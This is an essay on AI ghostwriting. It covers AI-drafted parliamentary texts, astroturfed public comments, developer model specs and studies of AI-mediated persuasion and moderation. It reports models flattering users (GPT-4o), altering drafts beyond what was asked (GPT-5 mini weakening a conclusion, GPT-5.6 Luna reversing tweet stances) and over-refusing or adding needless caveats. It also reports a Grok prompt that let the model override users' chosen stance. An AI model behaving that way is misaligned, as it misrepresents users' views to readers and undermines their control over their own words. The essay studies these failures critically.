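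Smith suspects that the Canadian figure is too high, because detectors make mistakes and parliamentary speeches are full of stock phrases. Allen (2026) tested for this problem in a small study of the Welsh parliament, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*. Pangram, an AI detector, flagged none of 300 extracts from before ChatGPT's release and 43 of 300 later ones of similar length and type. The share flagged rose from 1% in 2024–25 to 15% in early 2026 and 27% after that year's election. Stock phrases were presumably as common before ChatGPT, so they can't explain the rise. With no errors in 300 extracts, the true rate of false alarms is probably below about 1%.

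Telltale phrases are weaker evidence. In September 2025 the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat accused Labour members of using ChatGPT because they kept saying "I rise to speak", according to The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches*. PoliticsHome had counted 601 uses of the phrase so far that year, compared with 227 in the first eight months of 2023. An increase that large suggests that chatbots had some influence, but some members used the phrase long before chatbots existed, so it can't prove that a chatbot wrote any particular speech.

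In July 2026, Bill Oliver, a legislator in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, was criticising proposals for advocacy offices when he read aloud, "Here's a more natural, flowing version of that section." *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all* (Beschizza, 2026) quotes the passage. The line makes the use of AI clear without a detector, and Oliver almost certainly did not check the text carefully. But the line also implies that the model was rewording an earlier version, so the opinions may have been Oliver's from the start.

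### Written statements and disclosure

Written texts show a similar trend. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a detector on 1,400 written statements to the British Parliament from 2014 to 2020, along with versions that models had generated from summaries of them. They then applied it to 4,209 later statements. In 2026 it flagged at least one paragraph in 15.5% of them. It had also flagged 2.4% of the statements from 2021, when AI use was very unlikely, so some of the 2026 detections must be false alarms. If the false alarm rate stayed the same and the detector missed nothing, the true share in 2026 was

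(15.5 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4) = 0.134, or about 13%

When applied to whole statements, the detector flagged only 2.1% of them. Most of the AI text therefore seems to be passages within statements otherwise written by people. The researchers trained the detector on texts written entirely by models, so it may also miss text that AI only lightly revised.

None of the statements disclosed the use of AI. British government guidance asks officials to be open about it but doesn't cover members of parliament, according to Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026). The detector can't show whether the AI passages expressed the politicians' views. Comparing flagged speeches or statements with their speakers' votes and earlier positions would test this more directly, but nobody has done so yet.

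Politicians also receive a lot of text that AI may have written. The Labour MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that he gets more than 500 emails a week, and defended using AI to deal with them. Davey (2026) argues in *The Slop Gap* that AI has increased this correspondence by making it easier to write to an MP. A model writing for an MP may then be answering a letter that another model wrote for a constituent.

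### Comments that people say they never sent

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality in the Los Angeles region, voted 7–5 against rules to promote electric heating over gas. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most agenda items attract fewer than ten. A public affairs consultant with ties to the gas industry had hired CiviClick, a company that sells advocacy software, to generate the comments. In *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, Takemura quotes the consultant's claim that the emails "made a massive difference in turning the tide".

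The regulator's staff later wrote to 172 of the people named on the comments. Five replied, of whom two confirmed that they had sent letters and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, their replies would be compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% of the comments being unauthorised. They probably weren't a random sample, because someone who had never heard of the rules might reply in alarm or delete a puzzling email. The regulator considers its check inconclusive.

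Several messages also came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, and one thanked the regulator's executive officer for opposing a rule the regulator itself had drafted. In March 2026 California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

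Whether AI wrote the comments is disputed. The Los Angeles Times investigation, which GovTech reprinted, attributed them to a platform "powered by artificial intelligence". CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign, but confirmed that the company offers AI tools to personalise messages. The denials by three named people are better evidence of missing consent than of AI authorship, because a campaign can also send ordinary form letters in people's names without their permission.

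A comment sent without consent may still express the person's view, and one that the person sent may not. The school merger gives an example of each combination:

| | The comment matches the parent's view | The comment misstates the parent's view |
|---|---|---|
| **The parent agreed to send it** | A parent who opposes the merger reads a model's draft against it and sends it | A parent worried only about the bus ride sends a draft praising the merger without reading it |
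| **Nobody asked the parent** | A campaign sends a comment against the merger in the name of a parent who does oppose it | A campaign sends the same comment in the name of a parent who supports the merger |

The three people in California belong in the bottom row, but nobody has reported whether they opposed the heating rules, so their column is unknown. Consent can also be partial. Planning Magazine describes a British service that lets a person register an objection to housing projects, then automatically sends comments on every project under review. That person has agreed to object in general, but may never have read the reasons sent in their name.

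The two problems need different remedies. The Californian regulator is considering a secure portal for comments, which could confirm that a real person meant to send one. The portal would not show whether a parent who sends an unread draft praising the merger actually supports it. To check that, the board could add a question to its form asking whether the parent supports the merger, and compare the answer with the comment.

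### Messages to partners and relatives

People who ask a model for a personal message have usually agreed to send it, but it may not express what they feel. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They looked for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. One of their examples of a distorted action is a person who wants to protect a forest but, short of time, sends a model-drafted public comment that doesn't reflect this position.

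A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for potential distortion on four levels, from none to severe. Where the rating was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret. Finally, language models grouped and summarised similar cases so that the researchers didn't have to read users' private conversations. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since "moderate" counts as agreeing with "severe".

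Severe potential for each kind of distortion appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development. The most common way Claude might distort actions was by supplying complete scripts. In one group of conversations, users asked what to say to a romantic interest and received exact wording, emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. They sent the text with few or no changes and came back for the next message.

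The researchers found signs of an action that had actually gone against the user's values in 0.018% of conversations, with a 95% range of 0.016% to 0.021%. That is about 270 of the 1.5 million:

1,500,000 × 0.00018 = 270

One group consisted of about 50 people who had sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it at once. The model wrote the phrases "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition" in the summary to illustrate what users said, and they are not exact quotes. Several of the messages led to arguments, rejection or the other person blocking the user.

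Those consequences make regret an imperfect sign of low fidelity. A person may approve of a message, send it, and decide it was never really theirs only after it goes badly. They might have regretted a message in their own words just as much. But the method misses many cases, because it can detect regret only if the user returns to the same conversation and expresses it. Someone whose partner liked the message has no reason to tell Claude that it felt false. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their rates as a probable lower bound.

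The 0.018% is also a share of all conversations, about 40% of which concerned software. The study doesn't report how many people asked for a personal message and sent it, so it doesn't show the risk for someone who does. User approval would be a poor way to find the bad cases, because in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

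### Who counts as the author

People who say "it wasn't me" about a message they sent are distinguishing its author from its principal. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), by Draxler and colleagues, examined this distinction in two experiments, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people worked with AI on personalised texts. Participants generally didn't consider themselves the owners or authors of AI-generated text, but they didn't publicly name the AI as an author either. The researchers call this the AI ghostwriter effect.

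Personalising the AI's text did not change the effect. Participants felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, which suggests that taking part in the writing matters more than having the AI imitate one's style well. This fits the essay trial, in which heavy chatbot users were the ones who felt that the essay wasn't in their own voice.

The experiments also compared AI with ghostwriters whom participants believed to be human. Participants were more willing to regard a human ghostwriter as the text's owner, but the gap between ownership and declared authorship was larger for humans than for AI. People who conceal AI help therefore seem to be following an older custom, under which the person who signs a speech or memoir needn't name the writer, rather than concealing it simply because it is AI. The experiments had at most 96 participants and no real audience, so they are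 a limited guide to how people behave when their reputation is at stake. However, the silence about AI in British parliamentary statements fits the same pattern.

### Disclosure and readers' trust

Politicians have some reason to expect that people would trust them less if they admitted to using AI. Suvanto and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara in which nearly half of British respondents did not support parliamentarians using AI assistants. According to Davey, the prime minister's office had to issue a statement in November 2026 after a photographer caught an adviser editing a speech with ChatGPT. But Minerva Suvanto argues in Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* that hiding AI use is also a matter of trust for the people who read the texts.

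A survey about AI in general can't show how readers would react to a particular text. The readers in Röttger's study often trusted AI-assisted writers more, but nobody had told them that AI might be involved. To measure the effect of disclosure, researchers could show everyone the same speech and tell one group nothing, a second that the politician had disclosed AI help, and a third that a journalist had exposed it. Comparing the second and third groups with the first would show how much trust the politician loses in each case.

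Someone who cares only about keeping readers' trust would disclose when

cost of disclosing < chance of discovery × cost of getting caught

Suppose that writers who disclose their use of AI lose 10 points of trust on some scale, and writers who hide it and are found out lose 30. If the chance of discovery is 20%, writers who stay silent lose 6 points on average, so silence is the better choice. Disclosure becomes the better choice once the chance of discovery exceeds one in three. Detectors raise that chance for politicians and reviewers, whose texts are public and attract scrutiny. They raise it much less for the sender of a private apology, because few people would think to run a message from a partner through a detector.

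## What developers' rules say about writing for a user

The company that builds a model decides how it should handle requests to write on a user's behalf. OpenAI and Anthropic publish many of these choices and train their models to follow them. The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026, and Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. Developers elsewhere have begun to publish similar documents, but Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance on how to write one.

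In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and contrasts it with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Someone who wants an article or a letter will often get similar results from either company's AI.

### Whose instructions count

OpenAI gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Root rules come only from the Model Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system-level rules rank second, followed by instructions from developers who build products on its models, and then instructions from users. Guidelines rank last, and even a hint can override them. For example, OpenAI (2025) says that a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. Mowshowitz thinks this hierarchy is fundamentally unchanged in the new version of the Model Spec.

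Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* covers the February 2025 version. In that version, OpenAI made an objective viewpoint the default and told the model to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Both rules were at user level, where an explicit instruction from a user or developer overrides the default. A parent who asks for a comment against the school merger has given such an instruction.

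Developers' instructions rank above users', however. If the school district built its own comment-writing tool and told the model to stress the merger's benefits, that instruction would take priority over a parent's request to leave them out. OpenAI acknowledged that users may not know such instructions exist. It promises to be open about the important rules behind a model's behaviour in its own consumer products, but it only encourages outside developers to do the same.

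The main limit on the district is OpenAI's commitment not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". That would plainly cover a campaign that sends thousands of comments in the names of people who never agreed to them, but it is harder to say whether it covers one hidden sentence in favour of a merger.

### Arguing a side on request

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the current Model Spec says GPT may take a side when a user asks but should otherwise approach questions objectively. The Spec also says GPT should not give people the answer it thinks they want to hear.

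Anthropic reaches the same position on requested arguments through its honesty rules. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) rules out even white lies, as well as true statements selected to leave a false impression. These rules apply only to sincere assertions, in which Claude tells someone what it believes. If they applied to every sentence Claude produced, it could hardly write a persuasive article, which is full of selected true statements. When a user asks for a persuasive essay, both sides know that the text is a performance, so writing it does not count as lying.

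This distinction depends on the user knowing that the text is a performance. The newspaper's readers see only an article under a person's name and will take it as that person's sincere opinion. In Goffman's terms, the exemption covers the model as author, but the person named on the article is the principal and is still answerable for what it asserts. The user can also forget the distinction and take a claim in a draft as the model's own advice.

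Anthropic asks Claude to serve people across deep political divisions, much as a mediator or civil servant would. By default, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral words rather than loaded ones, and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. It should also be willing to make the strongest case for a position it doesn't hold, in terms that the position's supporters would recognise. This last requirement is demanding but useful for a ghostwriting model, because a weak or grudging version of the user's argument wouldn't meet it.

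Neutral defaults cause trouble when the user has not chosen a side. A balanced answer to "What are the arguments about the merger?" leaves the parent free to decide, but a balanced comment sent to the school board in the parent's name gives the board the impression that the parent sees merit on both sides, which may not be true. A model that follows a rule meant for answers when writing such a comment could produce the kind of neutral essay that heavy chatbot users submitted in the trial on money and happiness.

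### When the model thinks the user will regret it

OpenAI made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the October revision. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models take more consequential actions, so they need to understand intentions that their instructions do not spell out. But a model that works out what a person means could also substitute its own opinion for theirs.

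One of OpenAI's examples, which Mowshowitz quotes, is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. GPT may raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but the user decides, even if GPT predicts that they will change their mind. Under this rule, GPT could warn the washing machine customer that a furious letter may backfire, but it could not write a mild one without telling them.

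In a second example, a user who once asked GPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the last two versions of the Model Spec, reports that OpenAI considers it a violation either to place the order without comment or to refuse outright. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception. Similarly, if a user who normally wants a polite tone asked for a blunt letter, GPT would ask whether they meant to drop the politeness this time.

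The revision also has new rules on memory. GPT should carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations, and distinguish what the user told it from what it inferred. This matters for a parent whose past chats suggest a political leaning but who has only ever mentioned the bus ride. However, Mowshowitz notes that GPT should, where possible, work such information into its answers silently or naturally. That is pleasant for a preference such as short paragraphs, but when GPT silently uses a guess about the user's opinion, the user will find the guess harder to catch.

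### An opinion article with one doubtful statistic

Suppose a resident asks for a 600-word newspaper article against the merger, including the claim that "nine out of ten school mergers lower test scores". The resident read this somewhere but can't remember where, and the model can find no support for it.

Both companies would want the model to write the article without adding a paragraph in praise of the merger. OpenAI warns GPT against turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture, according to 日本時事新聞, and Anthropic lists needless caveats and unrequested moralising among the faults of an overcautious model. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce unnecessary caveats, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

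The statistic is a harder case. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. The October version of its rules asks GPT to consider people who will use or rely on its work, including the newspaper's readers. Anthropic asks Claude to share relevant information by default, so Claude should tell the resident that the figure looks doubtful. Claude would not be lying if it included a false figure, because the article is a performance and not a statement of Claude's own views. The objection to printing the figure comes from Anthropic's separate rules on harm to other people.

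The most natural way to satisfy both documents is to write the article without the number, or with a marked gap where a source is needed, and explain the problem in a separate note. The resident keeps their stance and loses only a claim they would have had trouble defending. If the resident still wants the number included, respect for the user's choices conflicts with concern for readers. The answer probably depends on how false the number is and how much damage it could do, and two careful people applying the same document could disagree.

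| Situation | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for one side | Write it | Write the strongest case for it |
| User gives no side | Be objective | Give balanced information |
| User supplies a doubtful fact | Follow the guidance on unsupported premises | Tell the user about the doubt |
| Model expects the user to regret the text | Raise the point, then leave the choice to the user | Show concern for the user, but respect their right to decide |
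| Caveats | No unwanted lectures | No needless caveats |

### Rules for editing someone's draft

Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model translating, reformatting or correcting a text for a user was to change only what the user had asked it to change. In OpenAI's example, the model should fix the grammatical errors in a story without making all the characters speak formally.

By that standard, GPT-5 mini broke its developer's rule when it was asked only to fix the grammar of the essay against self-driving cars and also weakened the essay's conclusion. The rule clearly covers this case, so better wording would hardly have helped.

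In the October 2026 version, OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style, including an instruction to be warm, and intends users' preferences to fill the gap. That could help writers keep their voice, since a model with no house style to apply may be less likely to replace theirs. It could also change very little, because the models Van Nuenen studied already shared habits that no published rule required, such as adding dashes and removing contractions. Those habits presumably came from training.

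Anthropic gives Claude a more general instruction to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. This also applies to editing, since someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay has not asked for a new conclusion, but Claude must judge how much change is too much. Neither company has set a measurable limit on how far an edit may move a writer's stance.

### Whether models follow the rules

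OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. A clear example is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which flattered users even though the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. *SpecEval* (2025) uses the episode to illustrate the gap between what developers promise and how their models behave.

OpenAI has since tested its models' compliance with the Model Spec as a whole. Later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Earlier models that reason before answering complied distinctly more than earlier models that don't, but this gap mostly disappeared in later models. OpenAI attributes part of the improvement to changes in the Model Spec, because it tested older models against rules written after they were trained. The overall score combines many kinds of behaviour, so a model could score well and still edit badly.

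Flattery also remains a problem. On the day it published the new Model Spec, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to make it more concise and less flattering. The update reached free users, subscribers to the cheap Go plan and people who weren't signed in, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. For Plus and Pro subscribers, it changed only the model they are switched to when they reach their message limits.

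### Google, Meta and xAI

Under Google's guidance for its Gemini app, which is similar to OpenAI's, Gemini should offer several perspectives on contested political questions unless the user asks for a particular one.

Meta has published more about results than about principles. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said the model refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. It also said the model refused one side and answered the other in under 1% of cases.

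xAI publishes the system prompts for Grok, as the test of "Explain this post" on X illustrated. In 2025 one of these prompts gave Grok unusual latitude. If a subjective political question tried to force a partisan answer, Grok could ignore the user's restrictions and pursue a non-partisan one. For someone who wants to know what is true, this may be a good rule. Applied to the resident's article, it would let the model decline the stance that the user had chosen. It is unclear whether xAI meant it to cover requests for writing as well as questions.

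### Company tests of political even-handedness

Anthropic's November 2025 test comes closest to ghostwriting because it includes requests for persuasive essays. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with each pair containing requests for the same kind of help from opposite political viewpoints. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether the answers matched in depth, engagement and strength of argument. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

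Llama's result shows why a low refusal rate is not enough, since a model can answer both sides and still write three full paragraphs for one and a few weak sentences for the other. The differences between the top four models are too small to mean much, especially as one of the models tested also graded the responses.

Anthropic also scored how often answers acknowledged opposing views, for example through counterarguments or qualifications. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28%. This is usually good when a model is answering a question, but adding a concession to the merger's supporters in an article under the resident's name changes the opinion the article attributes to the resident. Training a model to score well on this measure in every kind of request could therefore make it worse at writing on a user's behalf.

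OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation focused on conversational answers. It used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five prompts per topic worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI grader checked the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, escalating it, expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully without being asked, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models.

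Escalation is the fault most relevant to drafting, since Röttger and colleagues found that AI versions made writers' positions seem more extreme. Models also did worse in OpenAI's test when the prompt was emotionally charged. AI therefore probably exaggerates an angry writer's views more than a calm writer's.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed any political bias. Most of those answers have nothing to do with politics, so the figure says little about the ones that do. If political answers made up 1% of the total, for example, the rate among them could be as high as

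0.01% / 1% = 0.01, or 1%

### Why equal essays do not protect a draft

A paired test compares two texts that the model wrote from scratch. To find out whether a draft survives editing, a researcher has to compare one person's text before and after:

shift = stance after editing − stance before editing

Suppose a draft's stance on the merger is scored from 0 for firm opposition to 1 for firm support. A supporter's draft starts at 0.9 and an opponent's at 0.1, and the model edits them to 0.7 and 0.3. Both drafts moved 0.2 toward the middle, so the average shift is zero. The model would pass a test of even-handedness, even though both writers now appear much less sure than they are.

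The same model might write a forceful essay for either side on request. The request tells it which side to argue, but when it polishes a draft, it has to infer the writer's stance from the text. Sarcasm, hesitation and clumsy wording make this harder, and the model's defaults can then determine what counts as an improvement.

Tsirtsis and colleagues' audit of social media posts supports this distinction, because even GPT-5.6 Luna, newer than any model in the 2025 company tests, reversed the stance of some tweets it was asked to improve. Anthropic and OpenAI could adapt their existing tests fairly easily by giving the model opposing drafts instead of opposing instructions and measuring how much it changes each draft's stance.

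### The US order on neutral AI

Governments can influence these rules as customers. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that developers must not build into a model's answers.

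The order bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements in a model's output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. An official who asks for a one-sided speech has prompted the judgement, so a model that writes the speech complies. A hidden instruction in a system prompt that slanted every user's drafts would be much harder to defend.

The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance relies largely on vendor documents, such as acceptable use policies and model descriptions, and on a way for users to report problems.

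The order binds agencies and their suppliers, so it gives the parent no right to a neutral writing tool from a school district. It could still affect what the parent uses, because a company that adjusts a model for federal buyers may sell the same model to everyone. The word "intentionally" also limits the order. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have told GPT-5.6 Luna to make tweets more favourable to feminism, and a model with that kind of accidental slant could be sold to agencies without breaking the order.

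## How far a ghostwriting model should follow its user

OpenAI and Anthropic both let a model argue a side on request and leave harder cases to its judgement. How it should handle them depends on what a ghostwriting model is for. It could be an instrument, so that the text contains only the user's views. It could be an adviser, which raises doubts with the user but keeps them out of the text. It could share responsibility for what it writes, and so decline some requests or insist on changes. Or it could be a moderator, which makes public argument calmer and fairer for the benefit of readers and society.

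### Who answers for the words

In proxy assertion, one person asserts something through another, as a president does through a press secretary. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig argues in *Proxy Assertion* that the words commit the president, whom he (like Goffman) calls the principal, just as if the president had spoken them. If the statement is a deliberate falsehood, the president is the liar. The press secretary needs to believe only that the president wants to make the statement.

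Many spokespeople choose their own words, and Ludwig compares them to ghostwriters. Their principals authorise the gist of a message and can disavow details they never specifically intended. For example, the public did not hold the Trump administration to spokesman Sean Spicer's 2017 remark that Hitler had not used chemical weapons. A principal who later endorses a detail is committed to it, but that doesn't mean they intended it all along.

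Someone who signs a letter written by a model can't disavow its details as easily as a president can disavow a press secretary's wording. The president's audience knows who chose the words, and for Ludwig, proxy assertion requires the audience to understand the arrangement. The reader of a letter sees only the signature, so the sender has to answer for every sentence, including claims they barely noticed. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, warn that AI could lead to people being held responsible for claims they have not asserted.

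### The model as an instrument

The user has to live with the consequences of a text, which is a good reason to let the user decide what it argues. Speechwriters often reason this way. For *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession*, Świątczak-Wasilewska (2024) surveyed 20 of them, including writers for prime ministers and American executives. One who worked for a Dutch prime minister said they had written against their own convictions "a million times", because a speech reflects the speaker's opinions and not the writer's.

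Most of the speechwriters rejected Ernest Bormann's 1961 charge that ghostwriting deceives audiences much as plagiarism does. Their defenders reply that audiences know leaders have speechwriters, and that hiring one is like hiring an accountant. The speechwriters were defending their own profession, and Świątczak-Wasilewska found them through the profession's conferences. Their defence also depends on close collaboration. A writer for a Swedish prime minister described "hours and hours of dialogue", and others thought that ethical problems begin when speaker and writer collaborate too little. There is hardly any collaboration when a chatbot drafts a letter from two sentences.

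*Authorship without writing* defends AI drafts in a similar way, arguing that under certain conditions a person who uses a model resembles a senior scientist who guides a paper and vouches for its integrity without writing any of it. The comparison works for someone who directs and checks the draft, but much less well for someone who pastes it into a form.

Scale is another reason to treat the model as an instrument. A speechwriter who imposes personal opinions affects a few clients, but a popular model that did so could slant millions of letters in the same direction.

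Treating the model as the user's instrument is difficult because users rarely supply enough views to fill a page, so the model's defaults fill the rest. This position also treats following instructions and expressing the user's views as the same thing, but the two conflict when someone asks for a claim they know to be false.

### The model as an adviser

An adviser can tell users about a problem while they still have time to fix it. *The Speechwriter's Code of Ethics*, from the Professional Speechwriters Association, similarly requires human writers to confront a client who wants to include deceptive, misleading or false material. The writer raises the objection with the client, who then decides what to tell the audience.

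Objections can also improve the text. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) describes an experiment in which people wrote notes adding context to political posts, then revised them after AI feedback. The feedback argued against the note, reworded it or supported it. As the title indicates, engaging with counterarguments helped. A ghostwriting model could similarly tell someone writing an opinion article which objection readers will raise first, and let them decide whether to answer it.

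But advice can also change the user's opinion, as Cheng's experiments on personal conflicts showed. If a model gives every user the same objection, many opinions could shift in the same direction. This is less worrying than a slanted autocomplete, because the model's influence is visible. If the user ignores the advice, it does nothing for readers, such as a company that receives a false accusation the chatbot advised against making.

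### Shared responsibility

Even speechwriters who will argue almost anything have limits. Some of the American business speechwriters in Świątczak-Wasilewska's survey would not write for a tobacco executive or an anti-abortion group. Another would quit rather than write a speech aimed at harming people, but would write against their own politics and, though an atheist, had ended a speech with an appeal to God.

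Potential harm is a better reason for a model to refuse a request than dislike of the cause behind it. An anti-abortion group that one speechwriter turns away can hire another. If a widely used model turned such groups away, it would deny one side of a public argument the help it gave the other.

Under Ludwig's account, the principal is responsible for sincerity, but those who help can still share the blame. A locksmith who knowingly lets a burglar into a house is partly to blame for the theft, even without stealing anything. The speechwriters' code also requires writers to serve both the speaker and the listeners.

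Responsibility is harder to define for a model, which has no career or reputation of its own to lose. Sparrow and Flenady argue that a machine's statements can justify a belief only where people accept responsibility for them. In practice, the developer would share responsibility with the user, and a developer worried about lawsuits or bad publicity might make its model refuse too many requests.

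Still, an open refusal is better for fidelity than a secretly weakened draft. The user knows the model has refused and can write the text themselves, and nothing they didn't mean goes out under their name.

### AI rephrasing in arguments about guns

The case for moderation is that calmer arguments benefit people other than the writer. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested this with 1,574 participants in October 2022, pairing Americans who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat. In some pairs, GPT-3 intercepted one person's first message of more than four words and then a message on every other turn. It offered three alternatives, which restated the partner's point, affirmed that the partner's view was legitimate, or made the message more polite. The writer could send an alternative, edit one, or keep the original.

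Participants accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggested rephrasings. When a writer received at least one, their partner rated the quality of the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats did. Argyle and colleagues also measured democratic reciprocity, the willingness to respect political opponents and let them argue their case. The partner's score was 2.5 points higher, and about 6 points higher in chats that lasted for all four planned interventions. The assisted writers also scored higher on reciprocity, but they did not rate their conversations higher. The assistant caused no additional change in anyone's views on gun policy, and its benefits had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later.

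This is good evidence that AI can improve the tone of an argument without persuading either side, but weaker evidence that the messages stayed faithful to their writers' views. Argyle and colleagues checked that rephrasing left the mix of topics unchanged, but a message can still be about background checks while becoming less firm about them. The chosen rephrasings contained more hedges and more expressions of agreement than the originals. Some of these changes were courtesy, but others may have weakened the writer's position.

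### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind had a model write statements on behalf of whole groups. They named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people can reach agreement through free and rational discussion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system in Britain with 5,734 participants, usually in groups of five.

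Each person first spent five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and gave participants the statements that did best. Participants ranked those statements, criticized the winner, and received new versions based on their criticisms.

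Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were participants who had been trained and promised a bonus, not professional mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length.

To see whether discussion brought people together, Tessler and colleagues calculated

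group agreement = share on the larger side − share on the smaller side

A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20 percentage points, and one that splits 4–1 scores 60, so a single person changing sides adds 40. The average rise was about 8 points. That is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth discussion:

8 / 40 = 0.2

In one set of groups, the share of groups in unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge, but groups converged in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement. Mediation itself may therefore matter more than the use of AI.

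Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the machine gave their opinions a weight of 29% in its first statements and 36% in the revised ones, so it did not simply side with the majority. But in the researchers' online citizens' assembly of 200 people, many groups moved in the same direction. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, for example, rose from 39% to 51%. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between slanted statements and changes of opinion (*P* = 0.15). This is evidence against bias as the cause, but it doesn't rule out a small effect.

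### Criticism of agreement as a goal

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that participants never argued with one another, but wrote and voted alone while the software reconciled their views. Palomo Hernández also argues that the designers misread Habermas, who held that people in a discussion must be open to agreement but need not reach it. Habermas publicly distanced himself from the project in April 2025, according to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025). Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* similarly argues that by treating convergence as success, the designers had decided in advance that democracy aims at consensus.

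Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this, noting that a group statement can describe several opinions and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a disagreement. But the system still selects statements by how much it predicts members will like them, so it would choose a blunt account of an irreconcilable conflict only if that account was popular.

Participants also knew that an algorithm had written the statements. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that people may have trusted the system because they misunderstood its design and thought it objective. Some of its success could then come from its reputation for neutrality. The system also doesn't check facts, so if a group shares a mistaken belief, the system may produce a well-written statement of that belief.

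Neither experiment justifies making somebody's personal letter more moderate. A group statement is openly a compromise, and nobody signs it as their own opinion. A parent's comment to a school board is meant to be one of the opinions that a later compromise takes into account. If a model moderates each comment before the board reads it, the board can't see how far apart the parents are.

### What consent changes

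The people who received suggestions in Argyle's experiment could see each one and refuse it. With that consent, a model that makes a message more moderate is helping the writer, much like a friend who is asked to make an angry email more polite. Making the same edit without consent replaces the writer's judgement with the model's.

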